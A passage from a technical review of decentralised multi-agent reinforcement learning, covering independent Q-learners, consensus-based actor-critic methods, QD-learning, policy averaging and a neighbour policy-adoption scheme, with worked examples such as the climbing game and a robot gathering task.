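Before this work, there was little theory about ordinary Q-learners. Claus and Boutilier had argued informally that these learners reach an equilibrium in repeated cooperative games if they explore less and less over time. For a closely related learner, Arslan and Yüksel considered convergence established for two agents with a common payoff but unresolved for more than two agents in potential games.

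The learning cycles of Benjamin's robots have the same basic structure as these phases. In practice, independent agents may not start and end their phases together. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Su and Lu, 2024), a survey of methods that use no communication, describes a later result in which each agent keeps its own schedule and learning still converges, provided the phases are long and no agent's phases are too many times longer than another's. The survey also describes MA2QL, in which the agents actually take turns to learn. MA2QL also reaches an equilibrium that may not be the best. It needs an agreed order of turns, and its guarantee requires each agent to gather fresh experience on every turn, which takes a lot of data.

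How far an equilibrium can fall short of the optimum depends on the problem. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, give a two-agent example in which changing one number in the reward table can make the gap between a poor equilibrium and the optimum arbitrarily large. In the gathering task, a population split 60–40 between two corners meets the guarantees of all these theorems with a population-average return of 5.2 out of 10.

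### Reaching the optimum, and the price

An independent learner can get past 7 in the climbing game if it stops averaging. In 2000, Lauer and Riedmiller proposed a rule, now known as distributed Q-learning, in which an estimate can only rise. Jiang and colleagues write it as

Qⁱ(s, aⁱ) ← max( Qⁱ(s, aⁱ), r + γ max Qⁱ(s′, a′) )

where aⁱ is the agent's own action and the inner maximum runs over its next actions a′. The agent in effect blames every bad result on its partner's experiments. With low enough initial estimates in the climbing game, A ends up with 11, 7 and 6 for its three actions and B with 11, 7 and 5. Each is the best reward the action ever brought. Both agents choose action 1 and receive 11. In deterministic problems, where the same joint action in the same state always has the same result, agents using this rule converge to the optimal joint policy.

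The method fails when rewards are random. Suppose both agents play action 3 and receive either 14 or −4 with equal probability, instead of always receiving 5. The average is unchanged, but each agent records 14 for action 3 and prefers it to action 1. The agents end up with an average reward of 5, less than the 7 that ordinary Q-learners reach.

One compromise, *hysteretic* Q-learning, learns at full speed from results better than expected and more slowly from worse ones, so the effect of an occasional lucky result on its estimates eventually fades. Jiang and colleagues report that it copes better with randomness, but it has no proof of optimality.

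A newer method, BQL, separates chance from the partners' behaviour more carefully. An agent first averages over chance for one fixed behaviour of its partners, then takes the maximum over their possible behaviours. In the altered game, that gives 5 for both agents playing action 3, so they choose action 1 again. Jiang and colleagues state that BQL converges to the optimal joint policy even in random environments if the agent can sample every set of transition probabilities that its partners' behaviour could produce. A strict implementation would store separate experience for each set. The neural-network version keeps a single store and relies on the partners' changing policies to supply the variety.

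Other methods keep the averaging but make agents explore more when they do badly. Marden, Young and Pao (2014) give each agent a "mood", content or discontent, and discontent agents are much more likely to try other actions. According to Yongacoglu and colleagues, the agents spend nearly all their time at outcomes that maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs when experimentation is rare enough. This holds even if the payoffs differ between agents. The theorem covers repeated games, in which today's actions do not affect tomorrow's situation.

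Yongacoglu and colleagues extend the idea to problems with changing states. Their agents use the long phases of Arslan and Yüksel. At the end of each phase, an agent adds up its Q-values for its current policy over all states and compares the total with its best totals from recent phases, less a small tolerance. If the total is high enough, the agent usually keeps the policy or moves to a best reply, and switches to a random policy only with a tiny probability γⁱ (not a discount factor). Otherwise, it switches to a random policy with a much larger probability κⁱ.

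In the climbing game, agents earning a reward of 7 are content until one of them experiments. The drop in reward makes both dissatisfied, so they explore widely and eventually try action 1 together, which earns 11. They remember this reward for a while, and during that time they are no longer content with 7. An experiment can also move them away from 11, but they then search until they find it again or forget it.

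For an idealised version in which the agents know whether they are at an optimum, Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that the long-run share of phases spent there is at least

1 − Σγⁱ / (Σγⁱ + Π(κⁱ/|Πⁱ|))

where Σ adds and Π multiplies over the agents, and |Πⁱ| is the number of deterministic policies available to agent i. The practical algorithm approximates this version when the phases are long. The product in the formula is the probability that dissatisfied agents all jump to one particular joint policy at once. With κⁱ = ½ in the climbing game it is (½ × ⅓)², or 1/36. To guarantee 95% of phases at the optimum, each agent may then experiment in only about one phase in 1,400 while satisfied.

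That probability shrinks exponentially as agents are added. If each of the 250 robots in the gathering task chose only among the 5⁶⁴ deterministic policies that depend on its own cell, the permitted rate of experiments would be below 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰⁰. The formula is pessimistic because it counts only direct jumps to a single optimum, ignoring partial progress and alternative optima. Even so, it shows why a method that is certain to find the optimum eventually may be useless for a large population.

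Some of this delay is hard to avoid. If moving to the optimum improves the reward only when several agents change together, agents that share no information have to make the change at the same time by chance. Optimistic agents avoid the wait only by assuming that their partners will cooperate, which is safe only when chance can't produce rewards that look like the result of cooperation.

### Agreement without messages

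None of these results requires the agents to end up with similar policies, and in the two-target problem their policies should differ. In some problems, however, independent learners end up with nearly the same policy without communicating. Yardim, Cayci and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games*, prove this for large populations of interchangeable agents that each maximise their own return.

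Every agent starts from the same highly random policy and then repeats two steps. It first holds its policy fixed and estimates its Q-function from its own states, actions and rewards, waiting a number of steps between updates so that successive samples are nearly independent. In each state s it then chooses the new action probabilities u that maximise

Σ u(a) q(s, a) + h(u) − ‖u − π(s)‖² / (2η)

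The sum over the actions a favours those with high estimated values q. The function h, called a *regulariser*, is a bonus for keeping the policy random. The last term discourages large changes from the current probabilities π(s), and the learning rate η sets how strongly.

Under the conditions below, the expected distance between every agent's final policy and the equilibrium policy π* is at most

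ε + O(1/√N)

where the agents can make ε as small as they like by gathering more experience. Distance here means the sum of the differences in action probabilities, in whichever state that sum is largest. The term in 1/√N is the familiar mean-field approximation error. Since every agent is close to π*, any two agents are at most twice that far from each other.

The conditions are demanding:

- Rewards and movement probabilities change smoothly with the state, the action and the population's distribution.
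- For any fixed policy, the population settles into a single stable distribution, whatever its starting point. Yardim and colleagues ensure this by requiring K_s/2 + K_a/2 + K_μ < 1, where the three constants limit how much an agent's state, its action and the distribution affect where it goes next.
- One complete learning update is a *contraction*: applied to any two policies, it brings them closer by at least a fixed factor. This requires a sufficiently strong regulariser.
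- Every agent keeps trying every action in every state with at least some minimum probability.
- The agents' movements *mix*: after enough steps, each agent has some chance of being in any state, wherever it began.

The agents coordinate because each update is a contraction, which moves any policy closer to a fixed point, π*. If one update halves the distance to π*, ten exact updates reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. Two agents whose policies have drifted apart by chance both move back towards π*, and neither needs to know what the other has learned. The location of π* depends only on the problem. There can be only one such point, because an update would leave two fixed points where they were, whereas a contraction must bring them closer together. Networked agents can also reduce their differences by exchanging policies, which lets them agree in problems that have several equilibria.

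The gathering task fails these conditions. Robots on different cells that make the same move normally land on different cells, and so do robots on the same cell that make different moves. K_s and K_a therefore both equal 2, their largest possible value, and the stability condition gives 2 when it should be below 1. It would hold only if each robot were moved to a random cell in more than half of its steps. With four equally good corners, nothing draws independent robots to one in particular, though failing these conditions does not prove that they will disagree.

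A strong regulariser can replace several equilibria with a single one, but the new one may be poor. Suppose the members of a very large population repeatedly choose east or west, and each receives the fraction of the population that chose the same direction. Everybody going east and everybody going west are both equilibria, each with a reward of 1. Now add to each agent's reward a bonus of τ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how random the policy is. If x is the fraction going east, a best-responding agent goes east with probability 1/(1 + e^((1−2x)/τ)). For τ of at least ½, the only equilibrium is x = ½. Each agent then chooses a direction at random and receives ½ before the bonus, although 1 is available. Yardim and colleagues acknowledge that the bias from the regulariser does not vanish in their analysis. They study a game and make no claim about the social optimum.

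Independence may also slow the agents down. In Yardim and colleagues' analysis, a version of the algorithm with a central agent needs a number of steps that grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the error. Their bound for independent learners grows as 1/ε²⁺ᵃ, where a is a constant that depends on the problem and is zero if the problem is smooth enough. If a were 1, the bound for an error of 0.01 would be about 100 times larger without the central agent. The extra steps arise because independent agents make different random errors, so their policies drift apart unless each agent estimates its Q-function very precisely. Yardim and colleagues suspect that a better proof might remove some of these steps.

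### When several policies are optimal

Independent learners can in principle come close to the social optimum if they learn how their environment works, instead of adjusting a policy by trial and error. Bayraktar and Kara (2024), in *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control*, analyse agents that each observe their own state, action and cost, and the mean field. Each agent estimates the cost function and the probabilities of moving between states as weighted sums of known functions of the mean field. If the true cost and probabilities have that form, every agent's estimates converge to the true values, even if the agents explore in different ways. Each agent can then compute the social optimum for an infinite population on its own. This solution is nearly optimal for a large finite population, provided all the agents have computed the same one.

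Bayraktar and Kara give an example of what happens when agents choose different optimal policies. An infinite population is spread over two places, 0 and 1, and each agent's action decides its next place. The cost is zero if the population is split evenly or if everybody is at place 0. Between these two distributions, the cost is the distance to the nearer one. There are two optimal policies: toss a coin at every step, or always go to 0. If half the agents follow each policy, three quarters of the population end up at place 0. The cost is then ¼, the highest for any distribution between the two optima.

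The agents incur a loss of ¼ at each step from step 1 onwards, for a discounted total of β/(4(1 − β)), where β is the discount factor. With β = 0.9 the total is 2.25, compared with 0 if they all follow the same optimal policy. (Bayraktar and Kara print the total as β/(1 − 4β), but the series sums to the value given here.) Agents that agree on a policy at the outset need no further communication, and if there is only one optimal policy, they don't need to agree on anything.

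In the gathering task, robots that start spread evenly over the grid have four equally good corners to meet at. Suppose every robot correctly works out that the whole population should meet at one corner, and each then picks a corner at random. They end up in four groups, just as if each had walked to the nearest corner. Because the corners are equally good, something outside the optimisation has to break the tie.

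An engineer could get the robots to choose the same corner by building in a rule such as "prefer the north-west corner". This amounts to an agreement made in advance, and it works only if the robots share a sense of direction. An uneven starting distribution would often work too, because the corner the population can reach fastest becomes the best one, but only if every robot sees the whole distribution. Robots that see only their own cell would have to learn from one another which corner the rest had chosen.

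Agents in a small group can use a common reward to break ties between actions. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, optimistic learners eventually value actions 1 and 3 at 10 each, so they may choose different ones and incur the penalty. They can avoid this if each keeps the action with which it *first* received 10. Both first received it in the same round, so their actions match. This method works only if the reward has no randomness and all agents receive it together.

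### Comparisons with centralised training

The examples in this section are small, and worst-case theorems are of little use for predicting typical performance. The best-known empirical test of independent learning uses the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles from the computer game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one soldier, sees only what is nearby, and shares a reward with its team.

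In 2020, de Witt and colleagues tested independent PPO on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. In this method, each agent runs PPO, a standard single-agent algorithm, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Jiang and colleagues report that independent PPO performed about as well as methods that use centralised training with decentralised execution.

One plausible reason is that PPO limits how far a policy can move at each update. It compares the new probability of an action with the old one and stops rewarding the change once their ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. With a band of 20%, PPO gives no extra reward for raising an action's probability from 0.5 to more than 0.6 in one update. If all agents' policies change slowly, each agent's experience stays accurate for longer. But Jiang and colleagues class independent PPO as a heuristic because it does not solve the moving-target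 problem.

Independent agents can match a centrally trained team and still miss the optimum, because central training can miss it too. In the climbing game, a central critic would assign a value of 11 to both agents playing action 1. But if it rated each agent's actions by what the partner currently does, it would still value action 1 at −30 once the agents had settled on the actions with a reward of 7. The StarCraft result therefore suggests that the extra information used in central training was of little use in those battles. It leaves open how well independent agents would do in tasks where several agents must change their actions together.

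Such comparisons also depend on what counts as independent. Under the definition Jiang and colleagues use, agents may not share actions, experience or network parameters, even during training. An experiment that runs on one computer can easily break this rule. For instance, it may store all the agents' policies in a single neural network, so that the agents agree by construction.

Later methods add a guarantee to this kind of cautious learning. Jiang and colleagues describe DPO, which uses a lower bound on how much the joint return will change when all agents update at once. The bound is a sum with one term for each agent, and each term depends only on that agent's own policy and data. It includes a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from the old one. If every agent maximises its own term, the joint return cannot fall, even without communication. A related method, TVPO, also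 improves steadily and is proven to converge, but possibly to a suboptimal joint policy. According to Jiang and colleagues, finding a policy-based method that provably reaches the optimal joint policy without communication is an open problem.

The proofs for DPO and TVPO require penalties so heavy that learning could become extremely slow. The practical versions use lighter penalties that adjust during training, and the proofs do not cover those versions.

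## Reaching agreement by averaging with neighbours

Most of the guarantees for independent learners assume that all agents receive the same reward. An agent that sees only its own reward may never learn what is good for the group. Suppose three agents can follow one of two joint plans. The first gives agents 1, 2 and 3 rewards of 0, 3 and 9, and the second gives each of them 3. The first plan is better for the group, with an average reward of 4, but agent 1's own rewards will always favour the second. Agent 1 needs information about the others' rewards, and if it has a link only to agent 2, information about agent 3's reward has to pass through agent 2.

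The usual remedy is for agents to repeatedly average their estimates with their neighbours', which engineers call *consensus*. Agents can keep different policies if they average their estimates of value. If they average the policies themselves, they end up with a single policy, which may be worse than any they started with.

### Private rewards, shared estimates

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, give each agent an "actor", its policy, and a "critic", its estimate of what each joint action is worth to the whole group. The agents average only their critics across the network. They try to maximise J, the long-run average per step of the group's mean reward, instead of a discounted return. Q(s, a) therefore measures how much more reward than usual the group can expect after taking the joint action a in state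 s. A full table of these values would be enormous, so each agent i approximates them with a weighted sum of a few fixed features of the state and joint action, Q(s, a; ωⁱ) = ωⁱ · φ(s, a), and learns the weights ωⁱ.

At each step, agent i does the following:

1. It updates a running average μⁱ of its own reward rⁱ, and calculates how far the latest reward and the next state departed from its prediction:

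   μⁱ ← (1 − α) μⁱ + α rⁱ

   δⁱ = rⁱ − μⁱ + Q(s′, a′; ωⁱ) − Q(s, a; ωⁱ)

2. It corrects its value estimate using this error:

   ω̃ⁱ = ωⁱ + α δⁱ φ(s, a)

3. It sends ω̃ⁱ to its neighbours and takes a weighted average of their estimates and its own:

   ωⁱ ← Σⱼ c(i, j) ω̃ʲ

4. It adjusts the parameters θⁱ of its own policy:

   Aⁱ = Q(s, a; ωⁱ) − Σ πⁱ(b | s) Q(s, b, a⁻ⁱ; ωⁱ)

   θⁱ ← θⁱ + η Aⁱ ∇ log πⁱ(aⁱ | s)

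The sum in the fourth step runs over the actions b that agent i could have taken, with the other agents' actions a⁻ⁱ held fixed. Aⁱ is therefore the advantage of the action it took over the average action under its own policy. If Aⁱ is positive, the last formula makes that action more likely.

Averaging works here because the mean of all the δⁱ is exactly the error that a single learner would calculate if it observed the group's mean reward and held the mean of the agents' estimates. The mean estimate therefore moves as a central learner's would, apart from random fluctuations, and the exchanges keep every agent's estimate close to that mean. Private rewards keep pushing the estimates apart, but the disagreement fades because the step size α shrinks over time while the averaging weights do not. The policy step η shrinks faster than α, so the estimates have time to adjust to the policies they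 evaluate. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues use α = 1/t^0.65 and η = 1/t^0.85, so after a million steps the policy step is 16 times smaller than the value step.

The agents never send one another their rewards or policies, but each must see the state of the whole system and every agent's actions. In the gathering task, each robot would need to know the positions and moves of the other 249 at every step.

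### Conditions on the weights and the network

The links may change from step to step, and the weights c(i, j) with them. Zhang and colleagues require that:

- the weights an agent uses are never negative and add up to 1, and those that are not zero stay above some fixed minimum;
- the weights that the whole network gives to any one agent's estimate also add up to 1, at least on average over the randomness of the network;
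- c(i, j) is zero when i and j have no link;
- each exchange reduces the expected disagreement. Formally, the spectral norm of E[Cᵀ(I − 11ᵀ/N)C] is below 1, where C is the matrix of weights, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones;
- given what has happened so far, the weights do not depend on the rewards of the current step.

*Metropolis weights* are one choice that agents can make with local information. Two linked agents with dᵢ and dⱼ neighbours give each other's estimates the weight 1/(1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ)), and each agent keeps the remaining weight for its own. If agents 1, 2 and 3 stand in a line, every link has a weight of 1/3. Starting from the rewards in the first plan, and with no new experience coming in, their estimates change as follows:

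| Exchanges | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 4 | 5.33 |
| 10 | 3.92 | 4 | 4.08 |

Agent 1 now rates the first plan at nearly 4, above the 3 it gets from the second, without ever contacting agent 3.

The second condition makes the agents agree on the right number. If each agent took the plain mean of its own estimate and its neighbours', they would still agree, but on 3.86. Agent 2 has more neighbours, so its estimate would count one and a half times as much as either of the others. Agents learning this way would maximise a return in which agent 2's rewards counted more. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) analyses an agent that broadcasts its estimate but skips the averaging. Such an agent has even more influence, because the others keep moving towards its estimate.

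The fourth condition allows the network to be disconnected at every step. Suppose that at each step either the link between agents 1 and 2 or the link between agents 2 and 3 works, with equal probability, and the linked pair takes the mean of its two estimates. The spectral norm is then ¾, so each exchange removes at least a quarter of the expected squared disagreement. If the two links strictly alternated instead, the agents would still reach agreement, because the network is jointly connected. But no single exchange would meet the condition, because an exchange reduces no disagreement if the agent left out is the only one that disagrees. The condition is sufficient for the proof but stricter than agreement requires.

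### Agreed values, separate policies

For any fixed set of policies, all the agents' estimates are guaranteed to converge, with probability 1, to the same weights ω that a standard single learner would reach if it saw every agent's rewards. When the policies change too, each agent's policy parameters are guaranteed to converge to a point where its estimated gradient no longer changes them.

Agents that average their critics in this way share an estimate of which joint actions are best for the group, but each learns a policy only for its own actions. These policies generally stay different, which is an advantage in tasks such as the two-target problem.

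The agents reach only an approximate *stationary point* of the common return, where small changes in the policies bring no improvement. It is approximate because ten features can't represent millions of values exactly, so the estimated gradient may be biased. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents end near a local optimum if the approximation error is small, and they point out that no stronger result is available for this kind of learner, even with a single agent.

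In the climbing game, agents that have settled on a reward of 7 would stay there even if their critics agreed that 11 is available, because the fourth step, like the central critic discussed earlier, evaluates each action against what the partner currently does. Exchanging estimates solves the problem of private rewards but does not help agents change their actions together.

### Comparison with a learner that sees every reward

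Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated problem with 20 agents, 20 states and two actions per agent, which gives about a million joint actions in each state. The agents used ten features instead of a full table of values, which would have had 21 million entries. The links between agents changed at random, and each agent had about four neighbours at a time. The researchers also tested a second version, in which agents estimate the value of states instead of joint actions and average their estimates of the group's reward with their neighbours.

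The baseline was a central controller that received all 20 rewards and updated all the policies, which makes it stronger than the central agent in Benjamin's experiments. Both decentralised versions reached the same long-run average reward as their central counterparts and learned similar policies. The agents' estimates agreed with one another long before learning finished, but they converged more slowly than the central ones, probably because information takes time to cross the network.

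This problem is a weak test of coordination. Each agent's mean reward for each state and joint action is an independent random number between 0 and 4. The average over 20 agents therefore varies little between joint actions, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.26. A policy that spreads its choices over many joint actions will earn close to 2 whatever it has learned.

In a second, more realistic experiment, ten agents, each with its own target and reward, had to reach ten landmarks without colliding. They used small neural networks for both policy and value. Over ten runs of 200 episodes, the decentralised agents came close to the central controller's return, though slightly more slowly. The convergence proof does not cover neural networks.

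### QD-learning: agreeing on the optimal values

An older method does guarantee the optimum. In *QD-learning*, proposed by Kar, Moura and Poor (2012), in *QD-Learning*, every agent keeps a full table of Q-values and combines ordinary Q-learning with a pull towards its neighbours. With rewards in place of the costs that Kar and colleagues use, agent i's update is

Qⁱ(s, a) ← Qⁱ(s, a) − β Σⱼ [Qⁱ(s, a) − Qʲ(s, a)] + α [rⁱ + γ max Qⁱ(s′, a′) − Qⁱ(s, a)]

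where the sum runs over its current neighbours. Both α and β shrink each time the agents encounter the same state and action, but α shrinks faster, so agreement eventually dominates new experience. In the simulation that Kar and colleagues ran, β falls as 1/k^0.2 and α as 1/k, where k counts the encounters. If the two start out equal, β is about 250 times larger after 1,000 encounters.

Every agent's table provably converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1, provided every state and action keeps recurring and the network is connected on average. In a simulation, 40 agents formed a ring, each linked to its two neighbours, and each link failed half the time. The chance that all 40 were connected at any step was about 4 in 100 billion, yet their estimates agreed and converged at a rate reasonably close to that of central Q-learning. The problem had only two states and two actions.

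QD-learning avoids the trap of the climbing game because, like Q-learning, it estimates what the best choice would be worth, whatever choices produced the data. The critics in Zhang and colleagues' method instead evaluate the policies that the agents currently follow, which may be poor. In QD-learning, only one table of values is correct, and each update moves the estimates towards it on average. With the whole table for the climbing game, both agents would see that playing action 1 together is worth 11, and each could play it.

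Kar and colleagues do not take that last step, because their agents do not act. A remote controller chooses one action for the whole system, and all the agents see the state and the action. In their main example, temperature sensors in a building learn together how good a thermostat's settings are, each from its own readings. They leave agents that act to future work. If the action were the joint action of 250 robots, every robot would need a table with 5²⁵⁰ columns, and the robots would have to try all of those joint actions repeatedly. They would also need a common rule for breaking ties between optimal plans.

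### Averaging the policies

Where agents should all behave alike, they can average their policies too. Chen and colleagues add a second averaging step to the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, in which each agent takes a weighted average of its neighbours' policy parameters:

θⁱ ← Σⱼ c(i, j) θ̃ʲ

Here θ̃ʲ is agent j's policy after its own learning step. In homogeneous Markov games, where one shared policy can be optimal, they prove that all agents converge to the same values and policy under similar assumptions, including linear critics and a fully visible state. The common policy is again a stationary point, not necessarily the optimum. They leave the speed of convergence open. On a small example, averaging policies made learning slightly faster.

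Averaging policies that are already far apart can do harm. Suppose two agents must each choose between places A and B at the same moment, and receive 1 if they meet. One holds the policy "go to A" and the other "go to B", so they never meet. If they average their policies, each goes to A with probability ½, and they meet half the time. Either original policy, adopted by both, would bring them together every time. Among all policies that the two could share, the average is the worst. If both go to A with probability p, they meet with probability

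p² + (1 − p)²

which is smallest at p = ½. It is a stationary point as well, so the gradient gives the agents no reason to move away. Chance usually rescues them, because as soon as both lean slightly towards A, going to A becomes the better choice for each.

In a task with many steps, averaging can leave agents worse off than they were when they disagreed. Suppose half of the 250 robots in the gathering task have learned to walk north and then west to the north-west corner, and the other half north and then east to the north-east corner. Each robot has a return of 5 once it has arrived. If all of them switch to the average of the two tables, every robot in the top row chooses between west and east with equal probability at each step. The robots wander back and forth and spread out evenly over the row's eight cells. At any time, only a quarter of them are at a corner and the rest incur the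 penalty of 1, so the robots' return falls to about −7.

The group's Q-function for a given set of policies is defined as the mean of the agents' private Q-functions, so averaging those gives exactly the right result. Averaging policies is riskier because the return of an averaged policy has no such relation to the returns of the original policies. Chen and colleagues limit this risk by averaging after every small learning step, so the policies have little chance to drift far apart.

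Chen and colleagues also tested a practical version with neural networks on three simulated tasks (covering landmarks, pushing a ball and catching prey) with 15 and 30 agents. The agents learned when to average their parameters and with whom. They averaged about 95% less often than agents that averaged with everyone at every opportunity, but matched their performance in several tasks. Independent learners did much worse than fully communicating agents in all three tasks, but they also lacked the other agents' observations, so the gap can't be attributed to averaging alone. Policy averaging always helped agents that communicated sparingly, but it lowered performance in the prey-catching task among agents that communicated with everyone. The researchers suggest that agents with the same policy explore less and settle on a worse local optimum.

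Agents can also average policies without all behaving the same way. Chen and colleagues point out that in *Distributed off-Policy Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Policy Consensus* (2019), each agent holds a copy of the joint policy, which has a part for every agent, and the agents average those copies. Two agents can then agree that one goes west and the other east. However, each robot in a fleet of 250 must store and transmit 250 policies.

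### Acting on local information

The least realistic part of these methods is the requirement that every agent sees everything. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, remove this requirement for systems in which agents affect one another only locally. The traffic at a road junction, for example, depends on the lights there and on the traffic at neighbouring junctions. Each agent has its own state and action and a reward that depends on them, and the aim is again to maximise the group's average return. Each agent's policy is *localised*, meaning it depends only on that agent's own state.

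An event k + 1 links away needs at least k + 1 steps to reach an agent, and by then discounting has reduced its importance. Qu and colleagues prove that changing the states and actions of all agents more than k links away changes agent i's Q-value by at most

c ρᵏ⁺¹

where ρ is no larger than the discount factor γ. Each agent can therefore learn a *truncated* Q-function that ignores everybody further than k links away. It then adjusts its policy using the estimates of all the agents within that distance. Agents communicate only during training, and only with those nearby. If k is 0, they are ordinary independent learners.

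The resulting policies are close to a stationary point, with an error that shrinks in proportion to ρᵏ⁺¹. How small k can be depends on ρ. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the general bound guarantees an error in the Q-values below 0.1 only if k is at least 43. If the distribution of each agent's state also moves half the remaining distance to its long-run distribution at every step, k = 4 is enough. For agents in a line with two states and two actions each, the table has 262,144 entries with k = 4 and about 2.4 × 10⁵² with k = 43.

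*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) extends the method to problems without discounting, where distant influence does not fade automatically. The agents' effects on one another must therefore be weak enough to die out as they spread. *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) builds on the same decay property. The gathering task does not fit this approach, because any robot can turn up at any corner and change the rewards there. All 250 robots would count as one another's neighbours, so none could be ignored.

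When agents see only part of the state and their influence isn't local, they can exchange more information during training. *Networked Agents in the Dark* (2025) studies agents that exchange messages between training episodes and afterwards act only on their own observations.

### Rates and global guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove what happens in the limit but not how long it takes. Later work adds convergence rates and, in some cases, stronger guarantees about where learning ends up. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extends localised policies to agents with continuous states and actions, such as a generator's output. Its bound on how far the agents are from a stationary point has one term that shrinks as they learn and another that remains however long they train. The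 second term comes from ignoring distant agents' influence and rewards, and from using a limited number of features.

Two other papers prove more than convergence to stationary points. In *Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence* (2025), agents average the parameters of neural-network Q-functions over a changing network, and each updates its own policy from its own copy. The paper proves global convergence for the agents' common objective, and its analysis covers neural networks, which the earlier theory could not cover. *Foundation Model-Aided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Random Access Network Optimization* (2026) proves convergence to a neighbourhood of the global optimum, with an error that falls in inverse proportion to the length of training. Its agents reach agreement on rewards alone instead of on entire critics, which makes the messages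 much smaller. According to the analysis, this increases the error by at most a constant factor. The size of the neighbourhood depends on how well the networks can represent the true values, and errors in the critics have a larger effect as the number of agents grows.

These guarantees cannot hold for every cooperative problem. In the climbing game, agents that start at random reach a payoff of 7 even with exact gradients, so better estimates or a better network would not help. A theorem that guarantees the global optimum for such agents must either exclude such games through its assumptions or define a neighbourhood of the optimum wide enough to include the payoff of 7.

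## Adopting the policy of a better-performing neighbour

Agents that average their policies can end up with one that is worse than any they started with. They avoid this if each agent either keeps its own policy or copies a neighbour's whole policy. Every policy in the population is then one that some agent learned, and each copy brings the agents closer to consensus. To guide the choice of which policy to copy, each agent in Benjamin and Abate's method scores its new policy, and agents prefer to copy policies with high scores.

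### One learning cycle

Benjamin and Abate's 500 agents move on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, and their tasks include a larger version of the gathering task. The agents repeat this cycle 150 times:

1. Each agent clears its memory and takes 20 steps with its current policy. At every step it estimates the mean field by counting the agents in the cells it can see and filling gaps with its neighbours' counts. It then spreads the agents still missing evenly over the cells nobody has counted.
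2. After each step, it estimates the population's average reward from its neighbours' messages and stores that estimate with its observation and action.
3. It uses the stored steps to update its Q-function 20 times, which gives it a new policy.
4. It follows the new policy for E = 20 more steps and adds up its own discounted rewards. The total is the policy's score.
5. It broadcasts the policy and the score to its neighbours.
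6. It chooses one policy from those it has received and its own, and adopts that policy together with its score.
7. It takes one step in the environment, which may change who its neighbours are, and repeats steps 5 and 6 if there are more communication rounds.

To estimate the average reward, each agent starts with a list that holds only its own reward, labelled with its identity. In each round it broadcasts the list and adds any missing entries from its neighbours' lists, and at the end it takes the mean. In the earlier example of three agents in a line with rewards of 0, 3 and 9, the estimates after one round are 1.5, 4 and 6. After two rounds, every agent has the whole list and the exact answer, 4, whereas with repeated averaging agent 1 was still at 3.92 after ten exchanges. However, the messages are longer, because a list can grow to 500 entries. Benjamin and Abate allow only one round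 in most of their experiments, so an agent's estimate is the average over whoever is in range.

The Q-function is a neural network, because a table could not cover every possible distribution of the population. It takes in the agent's observation o, made up of its own cell and the estimated mean field, and returns a value for each of the five moves. The agent adjusts the network so that Q(o, a) moves towards the target

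T = r̃ + [τ_q ln π(a | o)] + γ Σ π(a′ | o′) (Q(o′, a′) − τ_q ln π(a′ | o′))

where r̃ is the estimated average reward, o′ is the next observation, the sum runs over the next actions a′, and τ_q is a small constant, 0.03. The term in square brackets is a penalty for actions that the current policy rarely takes. For an action with a probability of 0.5 it is −0.02, and for one with a probability of 0.01 it is −0.14. (Benjamin and Abate never let it fall below −1.) It keeps the new policy close to the old one. The last term adds a small bonus for staying random. The new policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(o, a)/τ_q).

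The score of agent i's policy is

σⁱ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴱ⁻¹r_(E−1)

where the rewards are agent i's own. With γ = 0.9, the first 20 steps carry 88% of the weight that an unlimited sum would have. (The printed pseudocode has the agents act on their old policies during these steps, but the accompanying text and proofs concern the new ones.)

In a cycle with one communication round, 20 of the 41 environment steps only produce scores, and the agents don't train on them. A central learner that pushes its policy to every agent needs no scores, so it could complete two cycles in the same time. The messages are also large, because every agent broadcasts all of its network's parameters in every round, and a network of the size that Benjamin and Abate use has about 180,000.

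### The adoption rule

Agent i adopts the policy of agent j with probability

exp(σʲ/τ) / Σ exp(σˣ/τ)

where the sum runs over all the agents x whose policies it can choose from, including itself, and τ is the *adoption temperature*. Suppose an agent can choose between policies with scores of 5.2, 5.0 and 4.0.

| Score | Chance of adoption, τ = 0.1 | Chance of adoption, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 88% | 47% |
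| 5.0 | 12% | 39% |
| 4.0 | below 0.001% | 14% |
| Expected score of the adopted policy | 5.18 | 4.95 |

Choosing a policy at random would give an expected score of 4.73. The agent does better than that at both temperatures, but at the higher one it picks the worst policy one time in seven.

Benjamin and Abate raise the temperature steadily from 0.001 to 1 over the 150 cycles. Benjamin explains that it goes up instead of down because the policies differ a lot in quality early in training, so the agents gain by consistently copying the highest-scoring policy. Later the policies are more alike, and a small difference between two 20-step scores may be luck.

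### Private scores for a common goal

The agents' objective is to maximise the population-average return, but they score policies by their own rewards. The average wouldn't work as a score because all 500 agents try out their new policies at the same time, so the average reward during those steps depends on the whole mixture and would be the same for every policy.

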